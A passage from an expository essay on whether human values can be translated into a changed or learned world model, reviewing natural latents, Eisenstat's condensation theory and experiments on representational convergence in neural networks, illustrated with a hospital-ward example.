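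Two agents' models can almost agree without sharing a concept, as the title of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests. Suppose a day nurse and a night nurse each write a chart with 10,000 bits of random detail. In Bob's model, the two charts are unrelated. Alice's model is the same, except that one time in a thousand the night nurse copies the day nurse's chart word for word. If Bob is right, a pair of charts provides on average only 0.0014 bits of evidence against Alice's model.

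Alice explains the rare identical charts with a latent that is the copied text when there is copying and "none" otherwise. This latent is an exact mediator, and either chart determines it to within about 0.01 bits. Bob thinks the charts are unrelated, so his latent can be a constant. If the two agents' predictions agreed exactly, Bob's constant would have to determine Alice's latent to within about 0.02 bits, but it leaves 10 bits undetermined. The error bounds cover imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not differences between the two agents' predictions.

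### Dividing up the observations

The choice of X₁ and X₂ determines which concept the theorem applies to. If they are photographs of a patient's left and right eyes, the natural latent is pupil size. If they are the patient's answer and the weather, the only natural latent is a constant. In the ward example, the natural latent is comfort because we chose two observations that both reflect it.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the division, and usually picture the two parts as separate in space or time. Their assumption seems reasonable for agents with similar senses, because where and when something happened doesn't depend much on the observer's theory. But there are a vast number of ways to divide space and time, and anyone translating a particular value has to find one that isolates it.

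Bob's latent also has to explain all the dependence between the two parts. If it takes several latents together to do this, the theorem applies to the whole set, and Alice's concept may be a complicated function of them. (Condensation, a later theory, deals with whole sets of latents.) The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information, but not that he has a concept of comfort or could easily compute comfort from what he has.

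### How many natural latents are there?

Unless X₁ and X₂ are independent, an exact natural latent requires some combinations of their values to be impossible. Let f₁ and f₂ be the functions that compute the latent from X₁ and X₂, which must always give the same result. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, f₁ and f₂ must agree on all pairs, so the latent is a constant. A constant is a mediator only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. On the ward with perfect observations, the impossible combination is a patient who claims to be comfortable while grimacing. If this happens even once in a million patients, there is no exact natural latent, although there is a very good approximate one.

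It isn't clear how common good approximate natural latents are. Temperature is a favorable case because a gas contains so many molecules that any visible chunk gives nearly the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell also expect to find natural latents in systems that forget most of their state over time but conserve some part of it, since both the early and late states reveal the conserved part. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* is more cautious about everyday concepts such as cars and trees, which probably require several latents that are natural in different ways.

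Some things people value leave too little evidence to meet the theorem's redundancy condition. A paralysed patient who wakes up during surgery may be in great pain without any sign of it in their answer or face. Comfort is then not redundant over those two observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation in the case where one matters most.

### Concepts without interventions

Natural latents make progress on the problem of choosing variables. If both agents predict two observations in the same way, the theorem shows that there is at most one natural latent, apart from its labels, and determines how it depends on the new model's latents. Neither agent has to name the concept in advance, but someone still has to choose the observations.

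The theorem doesn't cover interventions, however, so it allows bad translations. Bob could use either the pair of signals or the patient's answer as his mediator. Alice could then translate "comfortable" either as "both signals are low" or as "the patient claims to be comfortable". The two translations agree about every patient as long as nobody interferes. If the staff start paying patients to say that they feel fine, the second translation counts every paid patient as comfortable, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first. We would have to add the consistency condition for interventions to exclude such translations.

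The theorem also has no utility function, but adding one is easy. If U is defined on Alice's latent, its pull-back gives the same expected utility in both models when the errors are zero, and the bound on wrong guesses limits the difference when the errors are small. An inexact fit is therefore not an obstacle if only mediation and redundancy are approximate, but it is still an obstacle when the predictions differ, as the two nurses' charts show.

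The theorem also shows that the new model must have a counterpart for something people value if that thing is a natural latent and the new model makes the same predictions about the two observations as the old one. The balance of the four humours never met these conditions, because doctors could not determine it from two separate observations.

One latent can be a deterministic function of others without causing a problem here, but only because nobody tries to set them separately. Feedback causes no problem for the same reason. If the ward's loop between calm staff and comfortable patients settles each day into general contentment or general misery, a visitor can tell which in either the morning or the evening. The ward's state that day is therefore a natural latent, but we can't ask how to switch it from one to the other. The order of consent and treatment can be a natural latent if two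 separate records show it, but no such records show whether consent made the difference. Nobody has extended the theorem to a changing population, where Alice and Bob would first have to agree on which observations concern the same patient.

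## Can two agents agree on a whole set of concepts?

A realistic model contains many concepts, and each concerns only part of what the agent observes. Suppose the ward keeps three records of each patient's day. The nurse's note and the doctor's note both show whether the patient was treated and whether they were comfortable, while the pharmacy log shows only whether they were treated. The three records have no natural latent, because a natural latent must explain all the dependence between them and be readable from each one. Treatment is the only thing that all three show, and it doesn't explain why the nurse and the doctor always agree about comfort.

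*Condensation* (2025), by Sam Eisenstat, sets out a theory for whole sets of latents. The idea is to store information in pieces and label each piece with the observations it helps reconstruct. A good scheme lets us answer any question about the observations without reading much that we don't need. If two agents have good schemes for the same observations, many of their concepts have to match.

### Labels and scores

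*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes Eisenstat's latent variable model as a collection of latents Y_S, one for each set S of observations. S is the latent's label, and many latents may be empty. The only requirement is that we can compute each observation exactly from the latents whose labels include it. For the ward's records, we can put treatment under the label {1,2,3}, comfort under {1,2}, and each author's initials under the label of a single record.

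A question is a set A of observations that we want to reconstruct. To answer it, we read every latent whose label overlaps A. The conditioned score is the number of bits this takes:

score(A) = the sum of H(Y_S | the latents above Y_S), over every S that overlaps A

One latent is above another if its label contains the other's label and something more. Any question that requires the lower latent also requires the higher one, so we can use what we learn from the higher one to shorten the lower.

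Suppose the ward treats half its patients and each record's two possible authors are equally likely. Treatment takes 1 bit, and so does each set of initials. Comfort alone would take 0.997 bits, but takes only 0.756 once we know the treatment. The nurse's note therefore scores 1 + 0.756 + 1, or 2.76 bits. The table compares this scheme with one that puts all the information in a single piece and one that stores each record whole under its own label.

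| Question | Entropy of the records | Shared and private parts separate | Everything in one piece | Each record whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's note | 2.76 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 2.76 |
| Pharmacy log | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.76 | 2.00 |
| Both notes | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.76 | 5.51 |
| Nurse's note and log | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| All three | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 7.51 |

Eisenstat and Abram Demski, who reviewed the theory, both relate the score to compression. The single piece compresses all three records as well as the separated scheme does, and does badly only on smaller questions.

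No scheme can score below H(X_A), the entropy of the relevant records. Let Y_A be all the latents we read for question A. We can compute their joint entropy H(Y_A) one latent at a time, larger labels first, conditioning each latent on all those already counted. The score counts each latent's bits conditional only on the latents above it, so the score is at least H(Y_A). The latents determine the records, so H(Y_A) is at least H(X_A).

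*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) splits the excess along the same lines:

score(A) − H(X_A) = D(A) + H(Y_A | X_A)

D(A) measures any dependence between latents that the latents above them don't explain. The other term measures how uncertain we still are about the latents after seeing the records. The two bad schemes in the table each fail in one of these ways. When everything is stored in one piece, a question about the pharmacy log has an excess of 2.76 bits, all of it information about the other two records. When each record is stored whole, a question about both notes has an excess of 1.76 bits, because we read treatment and comfort twice.

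The need for shared concepts depends on the rule that we must read every latent whose label overlaps the question. Without this rule, the staff could prepare a separate answer to each of the seven possible questions and read only that. Every answer would be as short as possible, none would need a shared concept, and the score would not penalize the extra storage because it counts only what is read. The rule is reasonable for a filing system, but it is less clear that minds or programs have to retrieve information this way.

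Gillen and Chiang test the score on a less tidy case with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters in two groups, and all the clusters have roughly the same shape. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones needs the whole sequence to reproduce the last point. A neural network that turns one vector of random noise into all 36 points scores well only on the question about all of them. A model with separate latents for the shape, the groups' centres and the clusters' centres comes much closer to the lower bound on most questions. It still isn't perfect, because a few points aren't enough to determine exactly where the centres are.

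### When a perfect scheme exists

A perfect condensation has a score equal to the entropy for every question. According to Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10, a latent variable model is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. We can read each latent off any single observation in its label.
2. Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of every latent that isn't below it.

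The separated scheme for the ward meets both conditions. We can determine treatment from any record and comfort from either note. Once we know the treatment, comfort is unrelated to anyone's initials.

Carol's coin fails the first condition if each flip is an observation. Even if the bias can only be 30% or 70%, a single flip leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which it is, so the score for a question about one flip is too high by that amount. Treating a hundred flips as one observation nearly removes the excess.

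Some observations have no perfect condensation. For untreated patients, let the three observations be the first nerve signal, the second signal, and whether the two match. Any two of these are independent, so a latent that we could read off each of them alone would have to be constant. Only latents with a single observation in their labels are left, and storing the three observations separately takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2. This is deterministic overlap among the observations, and rearranging the latents can't remove it.

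### The agreement theorem

Gillen and Chiang call a latent together with everything above it an upward cone. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observations, then by Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15, the two agents' upward cones for any given label are functions of each other.

The reason is easiest to see for the label {1,2}. By the first condition, the nurse's note and the doctor's note each determine the first agent's cone. The second agent can compute the nurse's note from the latents whose labels include 1, and the doctor's note from those whose labels include 2. So each of these two groups of latents determines the first agent's cone. By the second condition, the groups are independent once we know the latents they share, so anything both groups determine, including the first agent's cone, must be a function of those shared latents. These are the latents whose labels include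 both 1 and 2, which make up the second agent's cone. For a label with more observations, we repeat the argument, adding one observation at a time.

This argument requires only that the first agent can read its concept off each observation and that the second agent's latents satisfy the independences, so the two schemes don't both have to be perfect. An agent that puts everything in a single latent satisfies the independences trivially, so its model determines the other agent's concepts even though it doesn't separate them.

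The theorem doesn't match individual latents. Suppose a second agent has no latent for comfort, but has M under the label {1,2}. M is 1 if the patient is as the staff expect (comfortable after treatment or uncomfortable without it) and 0 otherwise. This is also a perfect condensation, because either note reveals M, and M takes 0.756 bits given the treatment, just as comfort does. But M alone barely helps us work out comfort, since the patient is comfortable with probability 0.52 when M is 1 and 0.57 when M is 0. If we also know the treatment, T, we can work out comfort exactly, because the patient is comfortable if and only if T and M are equal.

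Translating values therefore requires the pull-back to use the whole cone. An agent that identified M with comfort because they share a label would value treatment at 0.81 and no treatment at 0.75. If treatment also carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent would stop treating patients, although with real comfort as the goal treatment would still be far better, at 0.71 against 0.25. The conditioned score is the same for both schemes. Eisenstat's simple score, which doesn't discount for the latents above, ranks the scheme with M higher because M has an entropy of 0.76 bits on its own, against 0.997 for comfort.

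### Imperfect schemes

When the scores aren't perfect, information from one concept can end up in neighbouring concepts. Suppose the second agent stores comfort twice, once among the nurse's private information and once among the doctor's, and has nothing under {1,2}. Its cone for {1,2} then contains only the treatment, which leaves 0.756 bits about comfort undetermined.

The argument for two observations still gives a bound. If Y* is the first agent's cone, Z* the second agent's cone, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₂₎ the second agent's latents for each observation, then

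H(Y*|Z*) ≤ H(Y*|X₁) + H(Y*|X₂) + I(Z₍₁₎;Z₍₂₎|Z*)

This has the same form as the bound for natural latents. In the example, the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.756 bits, so the bound is exact. Each additional observation for a label adds another term of each kind, so the bound may become too weak to use.

Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 lets us replace the second agent's exact cone with a somewhat larger set of its latents that captures most of the leaked information. For instance, adding the nurse's private latent to the cone recovers comfort completely. But a larger set is less like a single concept, and with a large enough set we would just be reconstructing the observations.

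As with natural latents, a small entropy doesn't guarantee that anyone could compute the translation. The second agent might encrypt its concept of comfort with a cipher that would take centuries to break.

### Back to natural latents

Gillen and Chiang show how to get natural latents from a condensation. They take any set of observations and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. This collection explains nearly all the dependence between the observations, and we can recover it when any one observation is left out, though perhaps not from one observation alone. They call it a weak natural latent. For the ward's three records, it consists of treatment and comfort. We can infer both from any two records, but we can't infer comfort from the pharmacy log alone.

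We get a natural latent in the usual, stronger sense if the chosen observations have almost no structure at lower levels, meaning that whatever any of them share is in the latents that contribute to all of them. The nurse's and doctor's notes meet this condition, so the pair of treatment and comfort is a natural latent over the two notes, although it isn't one over all three records. A single condensation can produce many natural latents this way, over different sets of observations.

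Conversely, we can build a condensation from a natural latent by putting the latent at the top, storing each observation whole under its own label, and leaving every other latent empty. If the natural latent's errors are at most ε, the condensation's scores are within 2ε of the minimum, because imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy each add at most ε.

The top latent has nothing above it, so its cone is the latent itself. This is why Wentworth and Lorell can match individual latents, while Eisenstat can match only cones. Their agreement result for two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

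### Almost perfect condensation

Requiring every latent to be readable from a single observation excludes ordinary examples such as Carol's coin. Eisenstat has since defined an almost perfect condensation by three conditions. First, there must be few latents. Second, we must be able to recover each latent, with little error, from any set that contains more than k of the observations in its label. Third, any two groups of latents that each include everything above their members must be nearly independent given the latents they share. For Carol's coin with two possible biases, k could be 99.

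Eisenstat asked how these conditions relate to the score, and *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* gives a fairly complete answer. A low score on the relevant questions implies the second and third conditions, but it doesn't limit the number of latents. The converse holds only for questions that include more than k observations from the label of every latent we have to read. A question about one flip doesn't include enough observations, so an almost perfect condensation of the coin flips can still have a high score on questions about few flips.

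If the labels in both condensations also differ from one another by enough observations, the two agents' latents should pair off one to one. Eisenstat has stated such a result without a full published proof, and it may need a further assumption, such as that no latent is superfluous. Even then, paired latents may determine each other only in context. If many records showed treatment and a smaller but still large number also showed comfort, comfort in one model could pair with M in another, and neither would determine the other without the treatment.

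Sometimes two agents' latents have no natural pairing. Suppose a patient's pain moves up or down by one step every hour. One agent divides the day at noon, then divides each half again, and uses the pain level at each division as a latent. Another agent does the same but starts at one o'clock. Both sets of latents explain the dependence between earlier and later hours, but they have no latent in common. At best, a few of one agent's latents together nearly determine each of the other's. That may be enough to translate a utility function, but it is weaker agreement than sharing a concept.

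### Condensation with programs

Entropies require a probability distribution over everything the agent might have observed, but an agent has only one set of observations. Algorithmic condensation replaces entropy with the length of a program. In Gillen's version, *A Way to Think About Condensation in the Algorithmic Setting*, a main program can look up strings in a list and must output the complete set of observations. To score a question about some of the observations, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still gets those observations right, then add up the lengths of what is left.

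Gillen's example is an image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, the program has a string for "red square", a string for each square and one for the background. Reproducing one red pixel takes the main program, the general string and the string for that square, which is a lot for one pixel. Reproducing the whole square takes the same three pieces, so the score for the square is close to the minimum. As with the coin, the concept is worth using only when the question is large enough.

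The method fails for a random sequence in which 70% of the bits are ones. Ideally, the main program would record the 70% and a separate short string would record each bit. Each bit carries 0.88 bits of information on average, so 1,000 of them should take about 880 bits. But each string is at least one bit long, so the total is at least 1,000. The best program therefore either ignores the 70% or stores the bits in batches, which raises the score for questions about a single bit. Gillen mentions a possible fix by Eisenstat, in which the top latent assigns probabilities to the other latents. A latent with probability p then adds log₂(1/p) bits to the total instead of its length.

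### When the observations change

The agreement theorem compares two descriptions of the same observations, with the same probabilities. An agent that changes its model may also acquire new instruments, and the theorem extends to this case if the larger set of observations also has a perfect condensation. Suppose the ward adds a monitor that shows treatment and comfort. Treatment's label grows to {1,2,3,4} and comfort's to {1,2,4}. Ignoring the monitor and merging any latents whose labels then match gives a perfect condensation of the original three records. So the old cone for {1,2} is a function of the new one, and a utility function on the old cone can still be computed after the change.

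The condition can fail. The two nerve signals of an untreated patient have a perfect condensation, but none exists once the agent can also observe whether the signals match. Losing an observation causes a different problem. If the ward abolishes the doctor's note, comfort appears only in the nurse's note. Its label shrinks to {1} and it merges with the nurse's initials, so the theory can't distinguish comfort, which the staff value, from the initials.

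Replacing the observations is even harder. If the new agent sees camera images instead of notes, somebody has to work out which image features correspond to "the nurse wrote that the patient was comfortable", which is the same translation problem, but for observations instead of latents.

### No interventions yet

Neither Eisenstat's theory nor its 2026 extensions define an intervention. One latent is above another because more observations reflect it, regardless of which causes the other. On the ward, treatment is above comfort because the pharmacy logs treatment. If the pharmacy logged comfort instead, comfort would be above treatment, even though treatment would still cause comfort. As with natural latents, we would have to add the consistency condition for interventions. No published theorem does this for maps between cones.

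Condensation still goes further than natural latents in choosing variables. Given the observations, it finds a whole set of concepts and determines each cone up to relabelling, but it doesn't settle which observations to use or how to choose between comfort and M. It also allows an inexact fit when the schemes are imperfect, but not when the agents' predictions differ. Overlap among latents is again harmless unless someone tries to set them separately, but overlap among observations can make a perfect scheme impossible.

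A changing population remains a problem because the labels are fixed. On a radar screen, the blips from one aircraft share information, so the aircraft would be a good candidate for a latent. But it produces different blips in different possible worlds, so no single label fits it. The results for order and feedback are the same as for natural latents.

A value has a counterpart in the new model if it depends only on a cone that the agent can read off each observation in its label, and the new model explains the same observations. The four humours don't qualify. If their balance is a coin toss that no record reflects, including it adds a bit to every question that depends on it, and an agent that condensed well would have dropped it before its model changed. An agent that valued the humours for their own sake would then have lost what it valued just by condensing its old model.

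## Do trained AI systems form the concepts that people use?

The theorems about natural latents and condensation show that two agents' concepts must match if the observations have the right kind of structure and both agents predict them in the same way. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world usually has such structure and that most minds, including artificial ones, learn it. If he is right, a system that learned medicine from its own data would probably have a concept similar to comfort, and the staff would only have to find it.

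### Nine claims in one hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine claims. Its main example is a rotating gear. We can look at any small patch of the gear to estimate how fast it turns, but we can't learn anything about a distant patch from the jiggling of one atom.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
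| Small summaries predict a lot about large systems | Observation |
| Most learning systems use subsets of the same small pool of abstractions | Experiments, or a theorem about a stated class of learners |
| The pool contains separate concepts (speed, temperature) and not every blend of them | Experiments, or a theorem about a stated class of learners |
| Any general system can learn any abstraction in the pool | Experiments, or a theorem about a stated class of learners |
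| People and machine learning models both draw on the pool | Experiments |
| Natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system carry | Experiments |
| A formal definition captures this redundant information | Theorems for whether rival definitions agree, experiments for whether they fit real concepts |
| Most information is not redundant | Observation |
| Local interactions, noise and chaos destroy the rest | Theorems about simple systems, observation of real ones |

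A theorem can't establish whether the actual world meets its assumptions. Wentworth's telephone theorem, for example, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The information that later variables carry about the first never increases along the chain, so it eventually levels off, and whatever survives in the limit must pass from link to link without loss. The theorem doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. It also applies only at infinite distance, so it can leave out information that matters nearby, such as the gear's speed, which noise would erase long before any trace of it reached another galaxy.

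In 2023, Jenner and colleagues found no theorem that implied any of the claims about shared learning. The translatability theorem has since shown which latents carry over between models, but not that training produces them. Jenner and colleagues also worried that Wentworth's project had gone almost two years without a major experiment, although he regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. Other researchers have run most of the relevant experiments, to find out whether neural networks become more alike as they improve.

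These experiments support three different conclusions. Two networks may arrange the same inputs in a similar way, they may contain the same latent, or they may both use that latent to produce their outputs. Translating a value requires at least that both networks contain the latent. For an agent to act on the value, both networks must also use the latent.

### Similar geometry

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that models that did well on more tasks represented the photographs more similarly. They also gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision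 models and the images' captions to language models, and listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. However, even the highest-scoring pair shared an average of only 1.6 neighbours out of ten (a score of 0.16), compared with 0.1 out of ten expected by chance.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. In the best solution, the similarity between a and b is, up to a constant,

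log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If every event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, then any two images occur together as often as their captions do, so both networks learn the same similarities. The argument fails if captions leave something out, as they nearly always do.

Huh and colleagues arranged colours in two ways, by how often they occur together in images and by how language models represent colour words. Both layouts roughly matched a standard chart in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. Networks can also be compared with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if scale, competence and training on several senses push networks towards a representation that brains share, each of these should also make networks more similar to brains. But even a strong match with brain activity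 would only show similar geometry, and wouldn't identify a particular concept.

Later work has mostly weakened the original claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways large networks can look alike by chance. CKA, a popular score that compares all the similarities between inputs at once, rises with the number of coordinates even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by counting only similarity above what shuffled captions produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded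 that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are.

The correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report that it changed the trend for one family of language models from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict by examining each model separately. The corrected trend stayed negative when they compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match. They therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for agreement in how inputs relate to one another, including the shortest tree of links that connects them all. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models' trees share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the neighbour counts.

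Vision and language models also share fewer nearest neighbours when there are more candidates. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set of captioned images from 1,024 to 15 million, and the score for overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. In a small set, both kinds of model might match a car with any other car, but among millions of images the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours among millions is a stricter test than ten among a thousand. The score is stable when the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set. Together, the two groups' results suggest that vision and language models share broad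 categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Recent models no longer become more similar to vision models as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continues on two older measures of language ability.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. A high score can therefore reflect a shared design. Still, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what networks converge to.

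Broad agreement between networks isn't enough for the ward. Two networks could both separate patients from furniture and sick patients from healthy ones, yet differ on whether a sedated patient is more like a comfortable one or an unconscious one, and the staff's values depend on that distinction.

### The same latent

Two networks can make the same predictions without having the same latents. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of models that includes most language models and image classifiers. Such a model represents an input x by a vector f(x) and each possible output y by a vector g(y), and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models make identical predictions, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then a linear map turns one model's representation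 into the other's.

If two networks' predictions are only nearly identical, there may be no linear map between their representations. For example, two networks might each place four labels at the corners of a square, with "cat" opposite "truck" in one and opposite "dog" in the other. If the label vectors are long, both networks give almost all the probability to the nearest label, so the arrangement of the other three barely affects the predictions. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also found markedly different representations in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

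This resembles the case of the two nurses' charts, where a tiny difference in predictions left Alice with a latent that Bob lacked. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that two agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, because their predictions differ. Even an exact linear match between two networks wouldn't show which coordinates are the natural ones. One network's coordinates could be the gear's speed and temperature, and the other's could be two blends of them.

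Other researchers look for individual concepts. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary of features for four language models. Of 90 features examined, 88 represented the same concept in all four models, and the other two matched partially. This is good evidence that the models share these features. But a shared dictionary is likely to over-represent features that the models have in common, so the figure doesn't measure what fraction of each model's concepts the others lack.

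Older results on individual features are mixed. Jenner and colleagues cite work in which AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired concepts that human players use. They also cite a study in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on a problem from algebra. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

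None of these experiments measures mediation and redundancy, and no published experiment appears to have measured both directly in a trained network. One could show a network the left and right halves of many photographs and pick out a candidate feature. Redundancy would be fairly easy to test by trying to predict the feature from each half alone. Mediation would be much harder to test, because the feature would have to account for everything the two halves share, including lighting, colour and texture.

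### The same latent in use

A latent can be present in a network without affecting the network's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent and see whether the output changes. Huh and colleagues describe an early version called stitching, in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another through a simple map. The combined network still worked well, so the later layers could use the other network's representation. But stitching transfers a whole layer, so it doesn't isolate any one concept.

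A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activity to push its output towards some concept or behaviour. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, after passing through a linear map, had similar effects in most cases when added to the 8-billion-parameter model. *SharedSAE* reports similar tests across separately developed models. Its feature for rock layers made Gemma 3 more likely to produce words such as "sedimentary" and Qwen3 more likely to produce their Chinese equivalents. Features for fragments of words had no coherent effect in any of the models.

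*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a stricter test. It fits a rotation between two models' vectors for one set of concepts, then uses that rotation to map vectors for other concepts, with different word stems, from one model to the other. The receiving model can be a vision model. The test is stricter because a rotation can memorize little, whereas an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to almost any network. The paper reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

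These experiments are the strongest evidence that networks share concepts, but they show only that a network responds when someone intervenes on a direction. The *Parasite Features* experiments on addition showed that intervening on a direction can change the answer even though the model hardly relies on that direction otherwise. The evidence also comes mostly from models of text and images. An agent's world model has to predict the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

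### Reasons to expect divergence

One explanation for the convergence so far is that the networks learn from the same kind of data. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so networks may be converging on a human view of the world rather than the world itself. Huh and colleagues think that more data and more tasks leave fewer representations that work for everything, which would make networks converge whatever they started from. A human view would be just as useful for value translation, because the aim is to match human concepts. The worry is that systems that later learn mainly from their own experiments might drift away from that view.

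Networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are less likely to form the same concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information, and suggest that the amount of shared information limits how similar they can become. They found that longer captions brought language models closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this, but the gains stopped at captions of 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

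The concepts a system forms also depend on its goals. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position but not its individual hairs, while a flea might care about the hairs. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a general system has many goals and can pick up a concept when it needs one, just as a person who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples. Huh and colleagues accept that narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

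The choice of variables can also determine whether there is any redundancy to find. Suppose two particles are 1 metre apart, in either order, and their midpoint is 10 metres to the left or right of a post. If we describe the particles by their two positions, the variables are partly redundant, because we can tell from either one which side of the post both particles are on. If we instead use the midpoint and the order, we can't infer anything about one from the other, so there is no redundancy. One objection is that physics favors descriptions by location, because things mostly affect what is near them. Jenner and colleagues answer that physicists use midpoints all the time.

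Finally, learners differ in how much they can compute. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to be more alike, because a larger network is more likely to contain the best solution. But human brains won't grow with them, so a large network may track distinctions that no person could follow. The human concept would then be, at best, a rough summary of several of the network's concepts.

### Harm, consent and freedom of speech

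Most of the evidence on geometry concerns places, objects, colours and the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Work on steering comes closer to values. According to *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), Cao and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models of the same family, including one for power-seeking. But that vector changes how a model tends to behave, and transferring it doesn't show that two models would agree on which acts count as seizing power, let alone on which acts are harmful or lack consent.

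Success with objects may not extend to concepts such as consent. Huh and colleagues give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something an image can't easily convey. Consent is also hard to show in an image, since a photograph of a treated patient looks the same whether or not she agreed. Text contains far more about both, but mostly as people's descriptions and arguments, and people disagree about what counts as consent. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a reader objects that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data comes nowhere near determining. The paralysed patient's pain is an example. If the objection is right, two systems could agree about every photograph and sentence without sharing the concept of such a thing.

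## What is left to decide once the concepts match?

Suppose the search finds that a trained system has a concept that agrees with the staff's judgment of comfort for every patient the ward has had. This still doesn't settle what the staff should value, because past patients represent only some of the situations that can arise. A value can depend on something that was the same for all those patients and that nobody thought to mention.

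### Sedation on the ward

The ward acquires a sedative that makes both nerve signals low with probability 0.99 and leaves the patient unconscious. One map from the new model to the old counts patients as comfortable if both signals are low. A second map also requires them to be awake. All earlier patients were awake, so the maps agree on every earlier state, and the pull-back ranks the old actions as before whichever map the staff use.

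| Action | Value if comfort means two low signals | Value if comfort means two low signals while awake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Treatment | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sedation | 0.99 | 0 |

Staff who adopt the first map should sedate everyone, and staff who adopt the second should never sedate anyone.

When the ward's τ and its rival τ′ disagreed about a drug, the staff could in principle have asked a patient how it felt. Here they may already know all the facts. A sedated patient feels nothing, including pain. Every earlier patient who was free of pain could also enjoy being free of it, so the staff never had to decide which of the two they cared about.

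Other parts of the old model don't settle whether sedated patients count as comfortable. In that model, comfortable patients lie still, don't grimace, chat with visitors and go home early. Sedated patients do only the first two, so the answer depends on which of these the staff treat as tests of comfort. The theorem about natural latents doesn't help either, because the old model makes no predictions about unconscious patients for the new one to match.

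Perhaps neither map is right. Many people would choose sedation for an operation but not for the rest of their lives. Let u be the value of being unconscious with both signals low, on the scale where comfort while awake has value 1. Lifelong sedation has value 0.99u, which beats ordinary treatment only if u is above 0.82. But if a patient has only a 0.1 chance of comfort while awake during an operation, sedation is better whenever u is above about 0.1. Setting u to 0.5 gives the sensible answer in both cases. We can't derive this number from the old utility function, which distinguished only comfort from discomfort.

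The same question would arise if the staff had bought the drug without changing their model. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem.

### The pointers problem

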